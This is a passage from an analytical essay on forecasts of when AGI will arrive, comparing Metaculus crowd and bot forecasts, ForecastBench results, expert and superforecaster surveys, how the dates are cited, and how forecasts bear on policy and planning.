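The prospect of three points in 2030 can motivate few people to forecast when AGI will arrive. The 400 who joined after February 2025 must have had other reasons, such as working out what they believed, taking part in an argument they cared about, or being right in public. Someone deciding whether to change career because of AI has a much better reason to get the date right than a place on a leaderboard.

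That explains why people answer, but it doesn't show that they answer carefully. In the June 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring, volunteers with no reward for accuracy made clearly larger errors than those who could win $100. The participants were ordinary online recruits, though, and people who seek out a question about AGI may need less encouragement. Money doesn't guarantee care either, as the poor forecasts in the $50,000 tournament on AI progress showed.

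Reputation is a better incentive than points, but it also favors short-term forecasts. Metaculus chooses its paid Pro Forecasters for their track records and for explaining their reasoning clearly. A track record can only come from questions that have resolved, but a forecaster can earn some respect now for a well-argued comment about 2035, whether or not it turns out to be right.

### Professionals against bots

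Ten of these professionals have represented humans in Metaculus's contests with AI systems. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes, without seeing the professionals' answers. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that no bot could make the team through luck on the 99 questions used for the comparison.

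The score for each comparison is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the bots' probability for what happened divided by the professionals'. A score of zero is a tie. The latest figure comes from Wilson.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
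| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

At a score of −20, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference was about 0.3%. Professionals took the top four places in an individual ranking for summer 2026, so the best individual forecasters are still human. But professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

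Adding more bots made the team worse. All 274 of the summer bots together scored −12.08. Many of them forecast poorly, but even good bots may add little to one another's forecasts. Metaculus surveyed the people who built bots for the spring season, and the ten most successful respondents all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version, with nine using GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 gets a question wrong, all nine of those bots may get it wrong too.

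Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup. One built by the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, behind two people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, and one called laertes was leading with 661 points to the best human's 621. A month earlier, Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning.

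De Neufville works with Preseen, but he is careful about what these results prove and compares them to exhibition matches. A Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot. Only two of the ten best humans from spring were in the top ten partway through the summer. A program that can check the news every hour also has an advantage over a person whose job prevents that, where scores are averaged over the life of a question.

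### The argument over ForecastBench

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish the best systems from superforecasters, as it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI also became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

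In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives overall scores on an index where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. General-purpose language models without special preparation scored a little over 61. Someone who put 68.9% on the correct answer every time would score 68.9.

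The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the ones the AI systems answer now. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions are, but admits that the adjustment gets less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their predictions, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the criticism is fair. *Not So Fast* also claims that Metaculus's professionals beat the bots "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but is out of date.

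Its most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench gives systems the current market price on some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in line. Dominus (2026) found that, by 11 August, 442 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the market price. None had beaten it by more than luck could explain, after allowing for the 527 forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than repeating the market price without making it less accurate.

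The same objection applies less to the contest with the professionals, because the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, though they could still search the web for betting odds. Together, the results are good evidence that AI systems now forecast about as well as leading humans on ordinary questions, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without human crowds to learn from.

### Bots and long-range questions

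Nobody has shown that AI systems can match the best humans on questions like the date of AGI. The spring contest's questions all resolved between January and May 2026, and a Cup lasts a few months. Not enough time has passed to score an AI forecast made ten years ahead.

Agreement between forecasters doesn't show that a forecast about the distant future is accurate. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and it gave 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. These estimates are encouragingly close, but all three could be wrong for the same reason, and it will take until 2040 to find out.

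In one clear case, human and AI forecasters have already made the same mistake about AI. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. By the end of November, AI had solved two. In the formula above, adding AI forecasters to the human ones increased N but did not reduce the shared error.

AI systems could still fix some of the weaknesses of the human crowd. FutureSearch's forecast about colds took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. At that price, a new AGI forecast every day would cost about $2,900 a year. The forecasts would stay current, and nobody would need to be rewarded in 2080. Making them independent would be harder. Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default, but de Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research. An AI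 system that looks up AGI forecasts will also find the Metaculus date, so a similar answer from it is only weak evidence that either is right.

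## How the forecasts compare with expert surveys, superforecasters and betting markets

Other forecasts of advanced AI give dates from 2028 to 2116. That range overstates how much the forecasters disagree, because much of it comes from people answering different questions in different years. The most useful comparison is with a group of superforecasters who, in October 2022, answered almost the same question as Metaculus's users and gave a date 20 years later than the users did.

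### The dates side by side

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has polled people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined date moved only from 2061 to 2059 in six years, according to *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and then to 2047 in the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. These dates assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

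The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that include superforecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a 2022 contest with 169 participants, and Hadshar wrote up its results on AI dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their peers, on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. LEAP's dates come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

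The AI Futures Project relies on a mathematical model and the judgement of a few people. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. This milestone comes before AGI. The table also includes Manifold's copy of Metaculus's general AI question.

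| Forecasters | What has to happen | When they answered | Sample | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | Same | 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | Same | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | Machines can take over every occupation | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2116 |
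| XPT superforecasters | Two-hour Turing test, knowledge questions, programming, Atari game | October 2022 | 32–34 | 2060 |
| XPT experts | Same | October 2022 | 23–24 | 2046 |
| Metaculus | Two-hour Turing test, knowledge questions, programming, model car | October 2022 | – | 2040 |
| Metaculus | Same | June 2026 | about 1,900 | February 2033 |
| Manifold | Same | April 2026 | 23 | 2036 (mean) |
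| LEAP experts | AI beats very good professionals at desk work | April–May 2026 | over 300 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Same | April–May 2026 | 60 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Early 2026 | 1 | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2026 | 1 | mid-2030 |

(The AI Impacts and LEAP samples are the whole survey or panel. For example, 1,714 of the 2,778 researchers answered the question behind the 2047 date.)

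The LEAP dates look earlier than they are because they assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 50% chance of arrival by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and interpolating between those dates gives about 2057.

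Manifold's 2036 is a mean, so a small chance of a very late date can make it years later. A trader commented on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about a demanding Turing test, that the page showed a forecast of 2031 even though the years 2025 to 2029 had 62% of the probability. The Metaculus curve also has a long tail, so its mean would probably have been later than its 2033 median. The two sites' forecasts may therefore have been close in spring 2026, though a market with 23 traders adds little evidence.

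### Almost the same question on the same day

The XPT question shared three of its four tests with Metaculus's general AI question. The fourth XPT test was to learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours, which Metaculus requires in its weak AGI question. The fourth test in the general AI question is to build a model Ferrari. That is almost certainly harder for an AI system than learning the game, so if the two groups had the same opinions, the XPT date should have been earlier than the Metaculus date.

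The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. On the same day, the Metaculus crowd's median for its harder question was 2040. Differences in definition and timing can't explain this 20-year gap, and the real disagreement was probably a little larger. The XPT experts were much closer to Metaculus, at 2046, but only nine of them specialised in AI.

One XPT team attributed its internal disagreement to how much history each person considered. Members who forecast early dates extrapolated from the rapid progress of the previous year or two, while those who forecast late dates looked back over about 75 years of AI research, in which many optimistic predictions had failed. Looking that far back is a good habit on questions about world politics, where superforecasters earned their reputation and dramatic change is rare. Metaculus users had chosen to answer a question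 about AGI and were more likely than superforecasters to be following the field.

XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters' date of 2060 is now 30 years later than the Metaculus date of 2030, but ten of those years come from the Metaculus crowd moving its forecast earlier since 2022.

Superforecasters have changed their minds too. In spring 2026, those on the LEAP panel gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The XPT and LEAP use different definitions and probably include different people, so nobody can measure the change exactly. But it would now be wrong to say that superforecasters as a group think AGI is far away.

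### How wording changes the answer

Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a date of 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. AI Impacts put the two questions to different respondents, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. News reports usually quote only the 2047 date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, which would make the headline date later.

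A survey can ask for the year by which something has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can also move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

The XPT's closing questionnaire shows how unstable such answers can be. Participants twice estimated the chance of a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, once as a definition of "transformative AI" and once simply as economic growth. The AI specialists gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2070 but only a 5% chance of the growth by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% and 3%. Participants earned nothing for accuracy on this questionnaire and may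 have rushed it.

LEAP had a different problem with wording. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each fitted best. The institute first reported these estimates as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But someone who was certain that progress would fall between moderate and rapid, and expected 70% of the panel to choose moderate and 30% rapid, would answer 30% for rapid despite having no uncertainty about AI progress. After critics explained the error, the institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

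### Insiders, outsiders and a model with three inputs

People who build AI expect much more of it than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Anthropic's staff know more about what its models can do, but they also have a financial interest in its success, and many chose to work there because they expected AI to become very powerful.

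Experts disagree among themselves too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and most of the same evidence, yet in early 2026 their forecast dates for the automated coder were two years apart.

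The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a simplified version of the model that makes such differences easy to trace. It starts with the "uplift", or how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. In the model, this gain doubles at regular intervals until AI can replace the programmers.

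Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows what happens if only the starting uplift changes.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Months | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
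| 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

The first figure is the low end of a study by METR, which measures what AI systems can do and suspected that its own result was too low. The last figure is the average estimate in an April survey of Anthropic employees, who may exaggerate. The two estimates are far apart, but the resulting dates differ by less than three years because exponential growth quickly makes up for a low starting value. The doubling time matters more. With Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 and a doubling time of ten months, the automated coder wouldn't arrive until early 2030.

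The AI Futures Project now says its forecasts assume AI companies go as fast as technically possible. Metaculus forecasters are supposed to allow for wars, regulation and a collapse in funding, so they should give a later date even if they agree with Kokotajlo about the technology.

### Estimates of catastrophe and extinction

In the XPT, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. A Metaculus forecast from 76 people put the chance of AI reducing humanity to that level at 2%, which is closer to the experts' median than to the superforecasters'.

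The superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, and the AI experts gave 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP forecasts from spring 2026 for the same threshold. The median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

Multiplying the answers to Metaculus's Ragnarök questions gives an 8% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, close to LEAP's figure for rapid AI progress. The agreement is partly a coincidence. Metaculus users gave a 33% chance of a catastrophe from any cause and attributed a quarter of that risk to AI. LEAP's experts gave only a 15% chance from any cause, even with rapid progress, but attributed about two thirds of it to AI. They were far more optimistic than Metaculus users about nuclear war, engineered diseases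 and other causes besides AI.

AI Impacts asks researchers the vaguer question of how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI is to be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer in 2022 was 5%, the same as in 2016, and another survey with a similar question found 2%. Respondents can count disasters that most people would survive, and the question has no deadline, so the 5% doesn't conflict with lower estimates of extinction by 2100. It is too early to check any of these estimates against what happens.

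### Who has been closer so far

AI's results in mathematics are the clearest test of these groups' forecasts. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a survey from late 2024. According to Todd, the respondents' median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. In November, Williams reported, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

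VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the earlier 2023 survey expected such a result in 27 years, or about 2050. So less than two years before AI did it, researchers had moved their date slightly later. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Metaculus users expected the next solution in 2031. They were off by five years, compared with 28 for the researchers, but the Metaculus users had an extra year of evidence.

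Todd took part in LEAP and compared its forecasts with what happened. The table adds one result from the institute.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
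| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on the first two lines were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist did even worse. METR published the new result on the third line while the survey was still open. The experts had started from a record of 1.5 hours and expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a single model achieved most of that increase within three weeks.

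Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most over the previous 18 months. Experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and things they predicted within six months usually took six to 18. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, which many people had considered extreme, also did well. The project estimates that real progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario's. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was at about $65 billion. It also wrongly expected China's government to have merged the country's main AI projects by then.

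The Forecasting Research Institute found the same order when it scored the XPT. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

These results come from one period of unusually fast progress, in which anyone with high expectations would have scored well. They are also weighted towards mathematics and programming, where AI companies have put the most effort. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd's forecast for AI revenue may prove too high.

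They should still change how much weight each date gets. Superforecasters had the best general record of any group in 2022, which seemed a good reason to prefer their 2060 to the crowd's 2040. That record has been a poor guide to their accuracy on AI, and the XPT date now deserves little weight. LEAP's dates are newer, but the panel gave them before the mathematical results of the autumn, and its other forecasts from the same survey were already nearly out of date when the survey closed. The AI Futures Project has earned more attention than such a small group of forecasters would normally get. But most of what it got right was about the pace of progress before AGI, and its model still relies on a guess about how far away AGI is.

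Someone who forecasts benchmarks accurately can also be wrong about AGI. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so the high scores count in their favour. But Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades because he doubts that benchmarks measure the abilities that matter. A score of 94% on FrontierMath counts against people who expected AGI to be late because they thought AI would be slow to learn mathematics, but it is no evidence against Erdil's view.

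### Whether the methods confirm one another

The forecasters' own explanations show that the surveys, crowds and models aren't independent, although their common shift to earlier dates impressed Sarma and colleagues. One XPT team noted that the Metaculus date for weak AGI had moved six years closer in 2022, and elsewhere called the crowd's record solid and suggested deferring to it somewhat. The trader who wrote the description of *AGI When?* quoted a Metaculus forecast and pointed to Barnett's criteria.

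The AI Futures Project has a similar problem with its own model. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. But he had chosen the inputs for all three and set the doubling time partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

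Forecasters who never read one another's work would still react to the same new AI models. That is a sensible reason to change a forecast, but three changes may then reflect only one piece of news. Suppose someone gives AGI before 2035 a 50% chance, and thinks a method's forecast is twice as likely to have moved earlier if AGI will arrive by then than if it won't. Three independent moves would raise the 50% to 89%. If all three methods had responded to the same news, it should rise only to 67%.

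The timing of the moves also suggests a common cause. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Lifland's went from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025. Over roughly the same months, Metaculus users moved their date for general AI more than three years later. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their medians about a year and a half earlier in the first quarter of 2026, and Metaculus users moved their date much earlier between June and October.

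## How the forecasts are cited and used

Most people who see a Metaculus date for AGI probably see it in someone else's article and never read the forecasting question behind it. They learn the range around the median, the tests a system has to pass, and the day the forecast was made only if the writer includes them.

### How a date changes as people repeat it

Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) contains one of the more careful citations. It reported that in November 2022 the forecasters saw "a 50/50-chance" that someone would devise, test and announce an AGI by 2040. It explained that the forecasters were not AI experts, referred readers to Metaculus for the criteria, and warned that other studies used very different definitions. A footnote added that the date had been 2058 as recently as March 2022.

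The text left out the range, though, and its conclusion merged definitions it had just distinguished. It combined 315 Metaculus forecasters with 812 AI experts and one detailed study, and concluded that most people who study the question see an even chance of "transformative" AI within 50 years, although a system could pass Metaculus's four tests without having a transformative effect.

The article came out in February 2023, and the same passage appeared that month in the World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023). By March the median for general AI was only about ten years away, so the date of 2040 was out of date by some seven years within weeks. Both publishers stated the month of the forecast, which is all a writer can do about this. (Credit can go astray as well. One online copy of Metaculus's weak AGI question names Our World in Data as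 the original publisher.)

In 2023 The Decoder, a news site about AI, announced in a headline that Metaculus predicted "human-like AI by 2026". The article explained that the date came from the weak AGI question. The date was a median, so the crowd gave an even chance of a later one. Its forecast for general AI, which is closer to what most people would call human-like, was about seven years later. January 2026 passed without a resolution, so someone who remembered only the headline would think the crowd had been plainly wrong.

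80,000 Hours has updated parts of its review of AGI forecasts. The review originally reported that in December 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Giving both dates is better than giving only the median. 80,000 Hours also criticised the criteria as too strict because they require robotics, and too lenient because they ignore long projects and new scientific ideas.

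In the later version, 80,000 Hours updated the main text to the February 2026 figures, which were 2029 and 2033. But the chart caption still has the estimate falling from 50 years to five, although 2033 was seven years away, and the summary table still gives 2027 as the date for a 25% chance. The review also treats the definition used by the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament as the same as Metaculus's, although one of their four tests was different. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, repeats the figures of 2027 and 2031 in the present tense without dating them.

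In RAND's report on AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues write that the Metaculus median moved from "about 2070" in 2020 to approximately 2033 in early 2026. The 2033 date is right. The 2070 date is probably the doubtful 50-year figure from 80,000 Hours, whose review they cite in the same paragraph, converted into a year. The conversion makes the figure look as if it was read off a graph, but adds no evidence for it.

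They also apply the fall from 50 years to five to the weak question, which those figures don't fit, and they give no range. They discuss Metaculus together with prediction markets, where bettors have to tie up money for years, and refer to "other" prediction markets, although Metaculus isn't one. They assume that its narrow criteria make its dates too early, but narrow criteria can just as easily make a date too late, for example if nobody has an AI attempt the car-building task.

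According to the RAND team, language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did most of the drafting, and people directed, checked and revised it. The researchers found invented citations, outdated facts and muddled concepts in the drafts, and each of them then reviewed every reference. Reviewing references can confirm that 80,000 Hours wrote "50 years", but not that the crowd ever forecast it. The error may not have come from the models, since 80,000 Hours had already published the figure.

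Government papers can be vaguer still. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which relies on research from 2023, reports that surveys put a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2068, and that some "prediction platforms expect AGI much sooner". The sentence doesn't name the platforms, give their dates or define AGI. The paper also calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress.

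Politicians don't necessarily use Metaculus's dates. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that reproduces British parliamentary debates, Lord Ranger of Northwood told the House of Lords on 3 February that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". Metaculus's date for general AI was 2033 at the time. He may have had one of the expert surveys in mind, but he didn't name a source.

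### Aguirre's own verdict

In an interview published in early 2025, Filan asked Aguirre how useful Metaculus had been to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Aguirre runs. "Surprisingly little," he answered. He valued the work of writing good questions and the record of who predicts well more than the forecasts themselves, which rarely surprised him. He could recall very few cases where he had thought something 90% likely and the crowd had put it at 10%.

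His best example of a useful forecast was the war in Ukraine. Metaculus gave a higher chance of war than most people did, and he believes that some people left the country because of it. He gave no names or numbers, so his claim is hard to check. But a forecast should help in a case like this, because it differed a lot from what people believed and came early enough for them to act on it.

He said that nobody cares about 70% versus 80%. He seems to contradict this by making an exception for the AGI question, where he thought 2030 rather than 2035 makes "quite a big difference" to AI safety.

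Turning the dates into probabilities makes the two statements easier to reconcile. Suppose that in February 2025 a researcher had to choose between a quick project and a programme that would finish in April 2030. The programme is worth twice as much as the project if AGI hasn't arrived by then, and nothing if it has. The researcher should choose the programme if the chance of AGI by April 2030 is below 50%.

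The crowd put that chance at exactly 50% in February 2025. If its whole forecast curve had been five years later, the chance would have been less than 25%, and the programme would have been clearly better. A change from 2030 to 2035 is therefore much larger than a change from 80% to 70%, and can affect what a sensible person does.

Aguirre told Filan that FLI wants a pause in AGI development now, compulsory licences for the most powerful systems, and no superintelligence until its developers can give something close to a proof of safety. FLI would presumably ask for the same things even if Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in 2035.

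Aguirre's condition for a good question is that everyone agrees what it means. AGI is the subject on which people agree least, so the date he considers most influential comes from the kind of question that least meets his standard. The forecast has also been unstable. By June 2026 it gave only about a one in three chance of general AI by April 2030, but in December its median was April 2030 again. A researcher who followed the crowd could have dropped the programme in 2025, wanted it back a year later, and then changed their mind again.

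Some evidence besides Aguirre's impression suggests that dates affect decisions. Sarma and colleagues describe war games from 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. But Sarma and colleagues also call the difference between 2027 and 2030 "of limited operational consequence". Both can be true, because a government that needs years to hire specialists and pass laws would be late for either date, while a student choosing a three-year degree might finish before the later one.

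### Running the campaign and the scoreboard

Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns to halt the development of AGI, and he has also chaired the board of Metaculus, which publishes the best-known forecast of when AGI will arrive. An early date makes a halt seem more urgent, so someone who distrusts FLI could reasonably ask whether he has any influence over the forecast.

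The main safeguard is that the forecasting is public. Anyone can take part, and Metaculus publishes the scoring rules, the criteria and how it combines forecasts. The headline date is the median of a curve built from about 1,900 people's forecasts. If all of those forecasts are active, the newest has about 1.2% of the weight. On the crowd's curve from October 2026, one person who put all their probability on very early dates would move the median about three weeks earlier.

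The forecast that governments and research institutes quote is better protected against one person than against a small group. Only about fifteen people entering very early dates on the same day could move it a year earlier. Moving it a year later would take even fewer, because the crowd's probability is spread more thinly over later dates. The effect would fade as other people updated their forecasts, and a sudden jump would be visible on the graph.

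No public evidence suggests that Aguirre, FLI or anyone else has tried to manipulate the forecasts. In the eleven months after February 2025, the forecast date for general AI shifted later by more than three and a half years, the opposite of what a campaigner for an urgent pause would want. Independent forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates later over much of that period. Manipulation by FLI is therefore an unlikely explanation for the large shifts, though this evidence can't rule out a small effect.

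A question's wording and resolution are easier to influence than its forecasts. Aguirre, who probably wrote the weak AGI question, has one of the three votes if people dispute whether a system has met its criteria, and he picks the other two voters. An announcement that weak AGI had arrived would make news and help FLI's campaign. He may well choose fair-minded experts, but letting someone outside Metaculus and FLI choose the whole panel would easily remove the doubt. This concern is smaller for the general AI question, because Matthew Barnett wrote it.

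Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, by which they mean mainly AI companies. FLI doesn't build AI, but it tries to change the outcome that Metaculus users are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues give a worse example of a conflict of interest, in which OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Aguirre, by contrast, talks openly about his roles at both Metaculus and FLI.

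### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, a forecast about AI can affect its own accuracy by changing how people behave. This is called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as his observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for planning, and companies worked to keep up with it because they expected their rivals to.

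A published forecast for AGI could change when AGI arrives. It might bring AGI closer by drawing money and talented people into AI companies, or delay it by alarming governments into slowing those companies down.

Suppose AGI would arrive in mid-2036 if nobody published a forecast, and Metaculus publishes a forecast of mid-2030. If the early date attracts investment that brings AGI forward by 18 months, the forecast is four and a half years off instead of six. If it instead persuades governments to delay AGI by 18 months, the forecast is seven and a half years off, so it scores worse even though it was an effective warning.

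Forecasters are supposed to allow for such reactions. Someone who expects FLI's campaign to succeed should enter a later date. But the published date then depends partly on a hard-to-test guess about how people will respond to published dates.

The Metaculus date probably has little effect on how fast companies build AI. The largest technology firms were already spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Sarma and colleagues, and their leaders have their own forecasts. A company may also spend heavily because it fears that a rival will build AGI first, even if it doesn't believe AGI is near.

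The forecasts more plausibly affect careers and charitable grants. A review by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, treats the Metaculus crowd as one of five groups worth consulting. The reviewer puts some weight on every group but mostly prefers to work out a date from trends in AI, which limits the crowd's influence. Nobody seems to have measured how many people changed jobs because the crowd's date moved.

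A new Metaculus median is unlikely to affect policy much, since governments react slowly even to advances in AI itself. The RAND team observes that policy didn't change dramatically when AI systems passed professional exams or reached the top of benchmarks meant to last for years.

### Planning with scenarios

Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift towards earlier dates a robust signal but any particular date a weak one, so they advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to plan for, rather than build policy around a single year. They compare this to a war over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is.

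The RAND team would immediately start preparations that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. It would time other measures according to the danger. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before companies release those systems. Help for workers can wait until AI visibly affects jobs, provided that governments have already set up the programmes and secured funding.

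The British government already uses scenarios to plan for AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures. In the mildest, "Slow Burn", AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Take-Off", it outperforms experts at virtually all of them, and systems that don't act as people intend pose severe risks. To make an earlier set in 2023, the office took five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

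The office deliberately doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. This avoids false precision, but departments need those estimates to set budgets. Suppose a £10 million programme would prevent £1 billion of damage in Take-Off and do nothing in the other scenarios. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of Take-Off is above 1%, so an official who doesn't know whether that chance is 0.1% or 20% can't decide whether to fund it. Aguirre's worried scientist had a similar problem, with an expert who would say only that a disaster wasn't very likely.

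Sarma and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that people can use the possibility of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending, and that money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Badly designed rules also do harm that is hard to see, because nobody can count the inventions they prevented.

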